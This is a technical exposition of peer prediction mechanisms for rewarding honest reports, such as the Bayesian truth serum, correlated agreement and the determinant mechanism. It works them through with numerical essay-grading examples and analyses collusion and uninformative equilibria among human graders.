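This is a large improvement on output agreement, where the constant answer pays 1.00 and honesty 0.70. But when alpha is 1, honesty also pays nothing on average. A share *x* of people receive ln(*x*/*y*), so the average information score is the sum of *x* ln(*x*/*y*) over all the answers. Because *y* is the geometric mean of the predictions, the average of everybody's ln(*p*) is ln(*y*), and the average prediction score is the sum of *x* ln(*y*/*x*), which is the same amount with a minus sign. The two cancel whatever people do, so no equilibrium can pay more on average than any other. People whose signal pointed to the true state still score higher than the rest. On a strong essay, honest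 graders who saw 1 earn 0.23 each and those who saw 2 lose 1.41.

With any other alpha, the average payment is (1 − alpha) times the average information score. If alpha is 0.5, honesty pays 0.067 and the uninformative equilibria still pay zero. Kong and Schoenebeck read Prelec's 2004 theorem as proving that honesty pays at least as much in total as any other equilibrium, without ruling out ties. In 2019, Prelec summarized the result in a way that is stronger in a different respect, describing honesty as the only strict equilibrium in an infinite sample, apart from relabellings. The numerical example is consistent with both. The uninformative equilibria are not strict, because a grader who switches from one answer to the other loses nothing.

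### Effort and collusion under the serum

Suppose that reading an essay takes effort equivalent to losing 0.10. With alpha at 1, payments average zero whether graders are honest or all agree not to read, so honest graders end up at −0.10 and the group does better if nobody reads. No grader would want to be the only one not reading, though, because the best a non-reader can do among honest graders is report 1 and forecast 55 per cent, which loses 0.34 on average. Setting alpha to 0.5 and doubling the payments raises honest graders' pay to 0.134, which is enough to cover the effort of reading.

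Lowering alpha lets people make money by forecasting badly on purpose. If everyone reports 1 but forecasts that only 1 per cent will, each earns an information score of 4.61. With alpha at 0.5, the bad forecast costs each person 2.30, so they still gain 2.30, more than thirty times what they would earn by answering honestly. This is not an equilibrium, since anyone could gain another 2.30 by forecasting accurately. The scheme would work only for a group whose members trust each other or can check each other's forecasts.

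Even with alpha at 1, a smaller group can profit at other people's expense. Suppose that 30 per cent of a large population secretly agree to report 1 whatever they see, and forecast accurately given the plan, while everyone else is honest and unaware. The outsiders' forecasts for 1 are too low, so 1 becomes surprisingly common. Members of the group gain 0.08 each on average and the outsiders lose about 0.03. Even a member who saw 2 has a higher expected score from reporting 1. By the same calculation, a group of 20 per cent roughly breaks even, whereas peer prediction with the quadratic score required 35 of 100 graders. If the outsiders knew about the plan and adjusted their forecasts, the group of 30 per cent would lose money. The serum therefore protects well against everyone giving the same answer when everyone expects it, but less well against a secret minority.

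### Small groups

Prelec's serum can also fail without collusion if the group is small. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people in which someone who saw "high" expects to lose 0.45 by being honest and to gain 0.30 by reporting "low". After leaving out two of the three people, the payer counts only one real answer and two imaginary ones, one "high" and one "low", so the share of "high" can only be one third or two thirds. An honest person who saw "high" forecasts 76 per cent, so "high" looks less common than predicted even when the one real answer is "high". With the same probabilities and a very large group, honesty earns 0.19 and lying loses 0.24. How large the group must be depends on the prior, which the payer doesn't know.

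Their robust Bayesian truth serum works with three or more people when there are only two possible answers. It also asks each person for an answer and a forecast. To score Ann's answer, the payer takes Bob's forecast of the percentage of people who will report 1 and moves it up if Ann reported 1 or down if she reported 2. The move is the same size in either direction, and as large as it can be while keeping both possible results between 0 and 100 per cent. The payer then scores the adjusted forecast against the answer of a third person, Carol, using a quadratic score between 0 and 1. The payer also scores Ann's own forecast against Carol's answer.

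This makes honesty a strict equilibrium because, under a quadratic score, the expected loss depends only on the distance between the forecast and one's real belief. Suppose Ann saw 1 and Bob saw 2, and Bob forecasts 0.333. If Ann knew what Bob had seen, she would put the probability that Carol saw 1 at 0.485. Reporting 1 moves Bob's forecast to 0.667, which is 0.182 from that belief, while reporting 2 moves it to zero, which is 0.485 away. Moving the forecast up is also better if Bob saw 1, so Ann doesn't need to know which signal he had. Overall, she expects her answer to score 0.79 if she reports 1 and 0.66 if she reports 2.

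The robust serum solves the small-group problem but makes constant answers attractive again. Honest graders earn 1.56 on average from the two scores combined. If everyone reports 1 and forecasts 100 per cent, everyone earns 2.00, the most the mechanism can pay. A forecast of 100 per cent can't be moved up, so the payer doesn't move it in either direction, and a grader's own answer doesn't affect that grader's pay. A colluder could therefore report honestly without losing any pay, but would have no reason to do the reading.

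In 2014, Radanovic and Faltings published a different design that works for small groups and any number of possible answers. Under a common prior, two honest people with the same signal must make the same forecast. The payer therefore rewards accurate forecasts and fines people whose forecasts differ from those of others who gave the same answer. Someone who saw 1 but reports 2 must either forecast like a person who saw 2, which is less accurate, or risk the fine. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that everyone can still report the most popular answer and forecast that everyone will report it. All the forecasts are then identical and perfect, so this strategy always pays more than honesty. In the numerical example, with the quadratic score, it pays 1.00 and honesty pays 0.79.

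### Why a swap of names can always match honesty

Before repairing this design, Kong and Schoenebeck prove a limit on what any repair can achieve. A mechanism that does not know the prior cannot always pay more for honesty than for a relabelling.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the graders' signals follow the usual table, where 55 per cent of signals are 1. In the second, the names of the signals are swapped, so 55 per cent are 2. If graders in the first world swap the names in both their answers and their forecasts, the payer receives exactly what honest graders in the second world would send. A payer who doesn't know which world this is must pay the same in both cases, so graders who swap in the first world earn what honest graders earn in the second, and vice versa. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping in both worlds, honest graders in each world would earn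 more than honest graders in the other, which is impossible.

With more than two answers, repeating the same relabelling eventually restores the original names, so the chain of inequalities returns to its starting point, as it does with two answers. The argument also shows that whenever honesty is guaranteed to be a strict equilibrium, relabelling is one too. The argument does not apply when the payer knows the prior, which is why the earlier rule with a penalty for unanimity could pay slightly more for honesty than for the swap.

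The limit matters little in practice, because relabelling answers takes as much effort as reporting them honestly, and everyone has to coordinate on the same swap.

### Paying for disagreement

In an earlier version of the same paper, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) describe the Disagreement Mechanism, which comes close to this limit. It makes two changes to Radanovic and Faltings's payments, and neither affects anyone's incentives.

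The payer divides the participants into two equal groups, pays each person by comparison with others in the same group, and subtracts the other group's average payment. Nobody can influence the other group's payments, so the equilibria stay the same, but the average payment is now zero and the reward for a perfectly predictable constant answer cancels out.

The payer then gives each participant a bonus that depends on two other people chosen at random. If those two gave different answers, the bonus is larger the more their forecasts differ. If they gave the same answer, any difference between their forecasts reduces the bonus. The payer measures the difference with the Hellinger divergence, which takes the square roots of the two forecast probabilities for each answer, squares the gap between them and adds up the results. By this measure, garbling the answers can only bring people's best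 forecasts closer together. If graders sometimes report 1 when they saw 2, for example, their reports depend less on the essay, so a grader's own signal is less useful for predicting what others will report.

In the numerical example, the forecasts of an honest grader who saw 1 and an honest grader who saw 2 have a divergence of 0.162. Two random graders give different answers 30 per cent of the time, so honest graders earn 0.30 × 0.162 = 0.049 on average. If everyone ignores the essay and forecasts correctly, all the forecasts are the same and the bonus is zero. In the table comparing the designs, amounts are comparable only within a column.

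| What everyone does | Serum, alpha 1 | Serum, alpha 0.5 | Robust serum | Radanovic and Faltings | Disagreement Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 0 | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Always report 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ignore the signal, report 1 with probability 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty pays strictly more than every other symmetric equilibrium except relabellings, which pay the same. The proof covers any number of possible answers and, in the 2018 version, as few as six people. It assumes a common prior and a technical condition ensuring that no two signals are the same signal under different names.

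Equilibria in which people play different roles can still pay more than honesty. Suppose six graders, in two groups of three, report without reading anything. In each group, two graders always report 1 and the third always reports 2. The graders who report 1 have one partner of each kind, so they forecast 50 per cent for 1. The grader who reports 2 forecasts 100 per cent for 1. All the forecasts are accurate, graders who give the same answer make the same forecast, and nobody gains by changing. The average payment is 0.31, more than six times what honesty pays.

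This depends on the group being small, because each grader's forecast leaves out the grader's own answer. When 100 graders split evenly between the two answers, their forecasts are nearly identical, and the plan pays only 0.0002. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the possible gain from any such plan shrinks to zero as the group grows, but their bound is loose. With two answers and 100 people, it only limits the gain to 1.13, over twenty times honest pay in the example. The bound doesn't fall below honest pay until there are more than 50,000 people.

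The mechanism treats different forecasts from people who gave the same answer as a sign of dishonesty, but real graders who both liked an essay may well disagree about how many others will like it.

### Prediction markets that settle themselves

Participants can also forecast in turn, each seeing the earlier forecasts. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses this idea to design a prediction market for questions that can never be settled. In an ordinary prediction market, people take turns revising a shared forecast, and once the outcome is known, the market pays each of them according to how much they improved it. This market uses the last participant's forecast in place of the outcome.

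After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. For each answer, a participant who moved the market's forecast from *q* to *p* receives *r* ln(*p*/*q*), where *r* is the probability that the final forecast gives to that answer. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and so should know the most. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise profit by exaggerating and pulling the final forecast toward their own. Exaggerating is no longer profitable when enough independent opinions come between a participant's forecast and the final one.

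In the numerical example, the question could be whether an essay is strong, with an opening forecast of 50 per cent. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, ten later graders are enough to make honesty strictly best. The first honest grader expects to earn 0.21 and the second 0.13, because each new opinion adds less information to the market's forecast. If everyone instead repeats 50 per cent, nobody improves the forecast and all of these payments are zero.

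There are two exceptions to this zero. First, the last ten participants collect the flat fee whatever they say. If the payer sets the closing probability at 2 per cent, so that the market has 50 participants on average, each participant has an 18 per cent chance of being among the last ten. A large flat fee would therefore pay people fairly well for doing nothing. Second, participants may agree on a forecast that differs from the opening one. If everyone plans to say 99 per cent, the first participant earns 0.64 by moving the forecast there, and everyone after that earns nothing. That one participant receives nearly as much as an honest market could pay all its participants combined, which is at most 0.69 on average.

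Later participants who expect the final forecast to be 99 per cent then lose money by moving away from it, whatever they think of the essay, and they have little other reason to go along with the plan. Honesty is an equilibrium only under fairly demanding conditions. Everyone must have the same prior, reason correctly from earlier forecasts, and receive a signal that carries at least some minimum amount of information. Signals must also be independent once the true answer is fixed, so the guarantee would fail if the same neat handwriting swayed all the graders. Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing the market with real participants to future work.

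## How does comparing reports across several tasks make constant answers worthless?

A payer who sees two matching marks on one essay can't tell whether both graders read it or both wrote "good" without looking. But most graders mark several essays, and their marks on the others show how often the two would match anyway. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced a rule that pays only for agreement above that rate. Graders report what they saw, as under output agreement, and make no forecasts.

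### One bonus task and two penalty tasks

The simplest version needs two graders and three essays. Both graders mark essay A, only the first marks essay B, and only the second marks essay C. Essay A is the bonus task, and each grader earns 1 if their marks on it match. Essays B and C are the penalty tasks, and each grader loses 1 if the first grader's mark on B matches the second grader's mark on C. B and C are different essays, so matching marks on them can only come from chance or from general habits, such as marking generously.

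If both graders always report 1, they earn 1 on the bonus task and lose 1 on the penalty tasks, so their total payment is always 0. In the numerical example, honest graders match on the same essay with probability 0.70. On two different essays, both report 1 with probability 0.55² = 0.3025 and both report 2 with probability 0.45² = 0.2025, so they match with probability 0.505. Honest graders therefore earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average.

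| What the graders do | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always report 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both toss a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both swap 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| One is truthful, one always reports 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| One is truthful, one swaps 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.495 | −0.195 |

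Any mark may count towards the bonus or the penalty. A grader's expected gain from reporting 1 is therefore the probability that the peer reports 1 on this essay, minus the probability that the peer reports 1 on some other essay. If the grader saw 1 and the peer is truthful, this is 0.727 − 0.55 = 0.177. Truthful reports of rare signals are rewarded for the same reason. In the earlier case where only one essay in eight looks bad, a grader who sees a bad one expects to gain 0.40 − 0.125 = 0.275 by writing "bad" and to lose 0.275 by writing "good".

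Graders must not know which essay is the bonus task. If they did, both could report 1 on it and give opposite answers on the penalty tasks, which would earn them 1 every time. Shnayder and colleagues suggest choosing the roles at random after assigning the essays. They also have each grader see the essays in a separately shuffled order, which blocks the ESP players' trick of choosing a word by the image's place in the sequence. If the order were the same for everyone, graders could alternate between 1 and 2. They would always match on the same essay but only about half the time on different ones, and would earn about 0.5 without reading. (They could also key their answers to something visible in the essay, such as its length, and shuffling doesn't prevent that.)

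Payments from a single comparison are noisy. Honest graders gain 1 about 35 per cent of the time, lose 1 about 15 per cent of the time, and get nothing otherwise. Dasgupta and Ghosh's general version compares the graders' average marks over several penalty tasks instead of one mark each. This leaves the expected payment unchanged, and Shnayder and colleagues note that similar averaging makes payments less variable. Adding 1 to every payment prevents negative payments.

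### The uninformative equilibrium still exists

"Always 1" is still an equilibrium under this rule, though not a strict one. If the peer's reports don't depend on the essay, a grader expects zero pay from any strategy, so changing neither helps nor hurts. But if reading takes effort, a grader who is the only one to read makes that effort for no pay. The rule does change how the equilibria rank, since honest reporting now pays 0.195 and every uninformative equilibrium pays zero.

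Honest grading can still pay more than constant answers after subtracting the cost of reading. Suppose again that reading costs the equivalent of 0.10. Honest graders net 0.095 and graders who agree not to read get nothing, whereas under output agreement they net 0.60 and 1.00 respectively. If reading costs 0.30, the payer can double the payments so that honest graders net 0.09. Constant answers still earn nothing, so larger payments don't make them more attractive, whereas they did under peer prediction.

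The rule also supports honesty better when some graders have stopped reading. Under output agreement, honesty began to fail once more than a quarter of peers always reported 1. Under this rule, if a share *h* of peers are honest and the rest report without reading, honesty earns 0.195 × *h* and not reading earns zero. With a reading cost of 0.10, honesty is worthwhile if just over half of the peers are honest. If the payments are ten times as large, about one in twenty is enough.

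Dasgupta and Ghosh extend this to trusted graders, who report honestly and are right more often than not. If there is any chance, however small, that an essay has a trusted grader, then full effort and honesty are essentially the only equilibrium, provided the payments are large enough. Under peer prediction, by contrast, "always 1" stopped being an equilibrium only when more than 70 per cent of comparisons were with a trusted peer. The payer doesn't need to know who the trusted graders are. The exception to Dasgupta and Ghosh's result is swapping 1 and 2, which can remain an equilibrium, though it pays less than general honesty. If 10 per cent of peers are trusted and all the others swap, a swapper earns 0.156 and a grader who switches to honesty loses 0.156.

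Colluding groups of any size also gain nothing from constant answers. Members who always report 1 earn zero whether the payer compares them with each other or with honest graders. Under output agreement and quadratic peer prediction, 35 colluders in 100 were enough to profit.

The mechanism guarantees that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty by everyone, and that honesty is the best response to honest peers. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. If a grader's peer swaps the labels, the grader loses 0.195 by being honest and earns 0.195 by swapping too. A payer who wants honesty to be dominant needs a different mechanism.

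### Accuracy and rare answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each essay is in fact either good or bad, and that effort determines how often a grader judges it correctly. A grader who makes no effort is right half the time. Graders who do make an effort may differ in accuracy, and the payer needn't know how accurate each one is, as long as they are all right more than half the time.

A grader's expected pay rises with accuracy. Suppose half of the essays are good and the peer is right 80 per cent of the time. A grader who is right 60 per cent of the time can expect 0.06, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time can expect 0.24. This gives graders a reason to be honest and, if the extra pay makes up for the extra effort, to read carefully.

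The reward for honest work shrinks when nearly all the tasks have the same answer. If two people who are each right 80 per cent of the time check images for offensive content, and half of the images are offensive, honest work pays 0.18 per image. If only 5 per cent are offensive, it pays 0.034, because two honest people who mostly answer "clean" will often match on different images too. The payer can compensate by paying more, but needs some idea beforehand of how lopsided the answers might be.

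### The Delta matrix

Shnayder and colleagues used the Delta matrix to give a much shorter proof that honest reporting earns the highest expected payment. Each entry in the matrix is the probability that two graders see a given pair of signals on the same essay minus the probability that they see it on two different essays. Signals on different essays are independent, so the second probability is the product of the two signals' overall frequencies. In the numerical example, the entry for both graders seeing 1 is 0.40 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.0975.

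| | Peer sees 1 | Peer sees 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader sees 1** | 0.0975 | −0.0975 |
| **Grader sees 2** | −0.0975 | 0.0975 |

A positive entry means that the peer is more likely to see one signal when the grader sees the other. Every row and column sums to zero because, whatever a grader sees, an increase in the probability of one peer signal lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount.

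The expected payment follows directly from the matrix. Suppose the first grader reports *F*(*i*) after seeing signal *i*, the second reports *G*(*j*) after seeing *j*, and *S* is the score for a pair of reports (here 1 for a match and 0 otherwise). The signals *i* and *j* occur together on the bonus task with probability *P*(*i*, *j*), and the graders then gain *S*(*F*(*i*), *G*(*j*)). The same signals occur on the penalty tasks with probability *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*), and the graders then lose the same amount. Adding up over all pairs of signals gives

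expected payment = Σ Δ(*i*, *j*) × *S*(*F*(*i*), *G*(*j*)).

The graders' strategies determine only which entries of the matrix count. An entry counts only if the reports match for that pair of signals. The most the graders can earn is the sum of the positive entries, 0.0975 + 0.0975 = 0.195, and to earn it their reports must match whenever they see the same signal and differ whenever they see different signals. This happens only if both are honest or both swap. Randomising can't raise the payment above this maximum, because the payment to a random strategy is an average of the payments to fixed ones. If both always report 1, all four entries count and they sum to zero. If only one grader gives a constant answer, the entries that count make up whole rows or whole columns, which also sum to zero.

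Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism strongly truthful if it pays strictly more when everyone is honest than under any other joint behaviour, except that it may pay the same when everyone relabels their signals in the same way. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has this property when there are two positively correlated signals.

### Why neighbouring grades cause trouble

The proof relies on every pair of different signals having a negative entry, and grades on a scale often violate this. A grader who finds an essay poor may think the peer is more likely than usual to have found it only fair. Suppose the payer asks for one of three grades and the probabilities are as follows.

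| | Peer sees poor | Peer sees fair | Peer sees good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader sees poor** | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| **Grader sees fair** | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Grader sees good** | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Subtracting the products of the totals gives the Delta matrix.

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| **Fair** | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
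| **Good** | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.17 |

If the payer rewards only exact matches, honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.28, but miss the two positive entries where one grader sees "poor" and the other "fair". If both write "poor" for every poor or fair essay, they earn those too, for a total of 0.34. Honesty is still a strict equilibrium, because a grader who merges the two grades while the other stays honest earns less. But merging by both graders is also a strict equilibrium, and it pays more. The payer then still learns which essays are good but can't tell the poor ones from the fair ones.

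Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this is in 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 courses on a large online platform. The questions offered at most five grades. The entries for different grades were all negative for only about a third of the questions with three grades, and for none of those with four or five. The researchers had only the students' reports, which they assumed were reasonably close to what the students really thought. If so, paying for exact matches would have given graders a reason to merge neighbouring grades on most of the questions with three or more grades.

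### Correlated agreement

Shnayder and colleagues' solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, keeps the bonus and penalty tasks but changes what counts as a match. A pair of reports scores 1 if its entry in the Delta matrix is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, "poor" and "fair" now match each other, so graders have no need to merge them. With two positively correlated signals, the mechanism is identical to Dasgupta and Ghosh's. (The first draft of the paper called it the "01" mechanism.)

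The payer needs to know only the signs of the entries. Honest graders collect every positive entry and no negative one. Since every score is 0 or 1, no joint behaviour can do better, whatever the probabilities. If either grader's reports ignore the signals, the payment is again made up of whole rows or columns of the matrix and comes to zero. Honest pay is strictly positive as long as the signals are related at all. Under this property, which Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness, no joint behaviour pays more than honesty and uninformative strategies pay strictly less, although other informative strategies may tie.

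| What both graders do | Pay for exact matches | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Write "poor" for both poor and fair | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Swap "poor" and "good" | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Always write "good" | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a tie because "poor" and "fair" have the same pattern of signs. The mechanism therefore treats them as the same answer, and graders earn the same whether or not they merge them. In Shnayder and colleagues' model, graders choose only between reading and not reading. A real grader could skim just enough to see whether an essay is good, and in this example would earn as much as one who read closely enough to tell poor from fair.

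Ties of this kind need not occur with longer scales. Suppose there are four grades, and each is positively related to itself and its immediate neighbours. A grader who sees 1 but writes 2 gets credit when the peer reports 3. Seeing 1 makes a 3 from the peer less likely than usual, so writing 2 lowers the grader's expected pay. In roughly half of the questions in the online-course data, no two grades had the same pattern of signs. For those questions, correlated agreement is strongly truthful, except for possible ties in which the two graders use different relabellings that leave every score unchanged.

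Changing the scoring table can't remove all the ties. Shnayder and colleagues prove that if a payer knows only the signs, no rule that scores bonus and penalty tasks in this way is strongly truthful in any case where correlated agreement is not. For some distributions, even knowing the exact probabilities isn't enough. Suppose "poor" and "fair" are equally common, relate to "good" in the same way, and are positively related to each other, but less strongly than each is to itself. For honesty to pay more than one grader alone swapping the two names, the scores for exact matches on these grades must add up to more than the scores for mismatches between them. But then the two plans that merge the grades, one always reporting "poor" for either and the other always "fair", pay more on average than honesty, so at least one of them beats it.

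### Estimating the signs from the reports

A payer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the graders' marks. This makes the mechanism detail-free, meaning the payer can run it without knowing how signals are distributed. The payer splits the essays at random into two halves and estimates a Delta matrix from the reports on each half. The signs from each half determine the scores on the other, so no report affects the table used to score it.

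Graders might still misreport on purpose to distort the estimates, but this can't earn them more than honesty earns with the correct table. Even if they could choose any table of 0s and 1s, they could collect at most the sum of the positive entries, which is what honest graders get when the signs are right. Honest graders therefore lose only through sampling error. The number of essays that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of grades and with the inverse square of the tolerated error. Going from two grades to five multiplies it by about sixteen, and halving the error multiplies it by four.

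When the payer estimates the table from the reports, some other strategies again earn as much as honesty. With the correct table fixed in advance, graders who swapped "poor" and "good" earned 0.14. If the table is estimated from their swapped reports, it is swapped too, and they earn 0.34, the same as honest graders. This is consistent with Kong and Schoenebeck's proof that a payer who doesn't know the prior can't always pay more for honesty than for relabelling. In the two-signal example, even a pair in which only one grader swaps now earns 0.195, because the payer learns that their reports are negatively related and rewards mismatches.

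### When the tasks differ

All of this assumes that nothing distinguishes the tasks in advance. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, consider a mapping platform that asks whether a restaurant is noisy, serves wine or has wheelchair access. "Yes" may be common for one question and rare for another, so comparing answers to two of them doesn't show how often people would match by chance on a third. Under a direct extension of correlated agreement, honest people in a three-question example lose 0.08 on average, while someone who always gives the same answer gains 0.15.

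For each bonus question, Mandal and colleagues take the frequency of each pair of answers and subtract how often that pair would occur, on average, across all the penalty questions the payer might have drawn. A pair scores 1 if the difference is positive. They prove that this mechanism is informed truthful if, for every question, the matrix of these differences is symmetric and has no zero entries. Constant answers no longer have to pay exactly zero, as long as they pay less than honest ones.

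Their proof also assumes that each person uses the same strategy on every question, and they leave other strategies to future work. This assumption is a serious limitation, because people can see which question they are answering. Suppose the first of three questions has the same probabilities as the numerical example. On each of the other two, both people see 1 with probability 0.15 and both see 2 with probability 0.55, so 2 is the usual answer.

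| Behaviour | Average pay per bonus question |
|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.26 |
| One person always reports 1, the peer is honest | 0.08 |
| Everyone always reports 1 | 0 |
| Everyone gives each question's usual answer | 1.00 |

In the last row, everyone reports 1 on the first question and 2 on the others without looking at the restaurant. Their answers always match on the bonus question and never count as a match on the penalty questions. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and it pays the maximum possible, nearly four times as much as honesty. A payer could avoid it by drawing the penalty tasks from the same question about other restaurants. This would restore the original mechanism, but each person would have to answer that question about several restaurants.

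Mandal and colleagues tested their mechanism in simulations based on reports from a real mapping platform, covering about 20,000 combinations of region, type of business and question. They report that it gave much better incentives than two earlier rules. The simulations treated the platform's reports as people's true signals, so they can't show how users would respond to the payments.

### When the graders differ

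Correlated agreement tolerates some differences between graders, because it uses only the signs of the Delta matrix. A strict grader and a lenient one can have different probabilities as long as every pair of graders has the same pattern of signs. With two signals, every pair only needs to be positively correlated. With more than two, the pattern can easily vary, for example if some graders use only the top and bottom of the scale.

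The payer could estimate a separate Delta matrix for each pair of graders, but a course with 1,000 students has nearly half a million pairs. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) instead groups people by how they report and estimates one matrix for each pair of groups, so the number of reports needed grows only in proportion to the number of people. An "A" from a student who uses only A and E might count as a match with a "B" from an accurate grader. It might also match an "E" from a contrarian who gives good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones, since the contrarian's grades are as informative as anyone's once the payer knows how to read them.

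The guarantee is approximate because the matrices are estimates and because people in the same group don't report in exactly the same way. Enough data can make the estimation error arbitrarily small, but it doesn't make the members of a group more alike. Agarwal and colleagues found that the error from grouping was small in eight sets of crowdsourced labels, even with few groups. They expect a course to collect a whole semester of marks before forming the groups and scoring anyone, so students would have to read carefully for months before learning what their marks had earned.

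## When is truthful reporting a dominant strategy?

Correlated agreement guarantees that no joint behaviour pays more than honesty by everyone, but it does not make honesty a dominant strategy. With two signals, honesty stops being best only if the peer's reports are inverted. On a longer scale, a lenient peer can be enough. Shnayder and colleagues describe a five-grade scale on which each grade is positively related only to itself and its immediate neighbours. Suppose the peer writes one grade above what they saw. A grader who saw a 2 and writes 2 gets credit if the peer writes 1, 2 or 3, which this peer does after seeing a 1 or a 2. Writing 3 also earns credit when the peer saw a 3, which is more likely than usual because the grader saw a 2. The grader therefore earns more by inflating the grade too.

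In a dominantly truthful mechanism, honesty pays an agent at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do. If the others' reports are informative enough, honesty pays strictly more than every other strategy except relabelling. Strong truthfulness and informed truthfulness instead compare everyone being honest with other joint behaviours, and they differ only in which of those behaviours may pay as much as everyone being honest.

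### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each person the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about the other. Shannon's version compares the probability of each pair of reports with what it would be if the reports were unrelated. In the numerical example, honest reports give

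0.40 ln(0.40/0.3025) + 2 × 0.15 ln(0.15/0.2475) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.2025) = 0.079.

Mutual information is measured here in nats because the logarithms are natural. If either grader always reports 1, the two reports are independent, so their mutual information is zero.

Honesty is dominant because processing a signal cannot raise its mutual information with the peer's report. Graders can process their signal by merging, swapping or garbling what they saw, but they have no other source of information about that report. Other measures that processing cannot raise would also work, as long as they are never negative and are zero for unrelated reports.

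One such measure is the sum of the absolute values in the Delta matrix, which is 0.39 in the example. The positive and negative entries sum to zero, so the positive ones make up half of this total. Correlated agreement pays honest graders that half, 0.195. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays half the total when both graders are honest and at most half otherwise. This shortfall prevents honesty from being dominant. If the peer swaps 1 and 2, the total for the reports is still 0.39, but the positive entries now correspond to mismatched reports. The rule still rewards matches, so an honest grader loses 0.195.

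A payer who estimates the signs from the pair's own reports avoids this. Kong (2019) points out in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that this version of correlated agreement makes honesty dominant if the number of tasks is infinite. Merging some reports still pays the same as honesty, as merging "poor" and "fair" did in the three-grade example.

The number of tasks matters because the payer sees only reports, not their probabilities. Estimating mutual information directly from a few reports distorts the incentives. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose honest answer to every question is "yes". This person is certain to earn nothing by answering honestly, but might earn something by changing a few answers to "no". *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction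 with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) notes that no finite number of tasks allows an unbiased estimate of Shannon mutual information. The average payment under any rule that uses *T* tasks is a polynomial of degree at most *T* in the probabilities, while Shannon's formula contains logarithms.

A mechanism can also make honesty dominant without making it the best-paid behaviour for the group. Kong and Schoenebeck consider paying graders for how much their report improves a forecast of the peer's report, as measured by a proper scoring rule. In the three-grade example, with the quadratic score, honest graders earn 0.187 each. If both write "poor" for poor and fair essays alike, they earn 0.241 each, because each report then shifts the forecast further. This is not an equilibrium, since either could earn 0.244 by going back to honesty alone. But if the two graders could enforce an agreement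 to merge the grades, both would earn more than they do by being honest.

### The determinant mechanism

Kong's 2019 mechanism makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy with a small, fixed number of tasks. It uses the determinant, which for a two-by-two table is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. The determinant is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975 in the example, and zero when the reports are unrelated.

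1. Give two graders the same essays, at least 2*C* of them, each in a separate random order.
2. Split the essays into two sets of at least *C* each.
3. For each set, make a table that counts how often each pair of reports occurred.
4. Multiply the determinants of the two tables and pay each grader the result.

With more than two graders, each grader's payment is the sum over all peers.

The smallest case has two grades and four essays, so each set contains two essays. A set's determinant is 1 if both graders give a 1 to the same essay and a 2 to the other. It is −1 if they rank the two essays in opposite orders, and zero if either grader gives both essays the same mark. For honest graders, the probability of a determinant of 1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.24 and the probability of a determinant of −1 is 2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.045, so the average is 0.195. The product of the two determinants averages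 0.195², or 0.038. The product protects honest graders from a peer who swaps the labels, because the swap reverses the sign of both determinants and leaves their product unchanged.

The calculation for larger sets is similar. Multiplying the number of essays marked (1, 1) by the number marked (2, 2) counts the ordered pairs of essays in which the first received two 1s and the second two 2s. The two essays in a pair are always different, and therefore independent, so each ordered pair contributes the product of the two probabilities on average. The same holds for the mismatches. A set of *m* essays contains *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so its average determinant is *m*(*m* − 1) times the determinant of the joint distribution of reports. With *C* grades, the argument uses *C* essays at a time. The two sets have no essays in common, so the average product of their determinants equals the product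 of their average determinants. After division by the known constants, honest graders earn the squared determinant of the joint distribution on average, which is 0.0975² ≈ 0.0095.

To include strategies, let *P* be the joint distribution of signals, and let *F* and *G* be tables of the two graders' strategies. Each row of a strategy table gives the probability of each report after one signal. Multiplying the three matrices (with *F* transposed) gives the joint distribution of reports, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. Therefore

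expected payment = det(*F*)² × det(*P*)² × det(*G*)².

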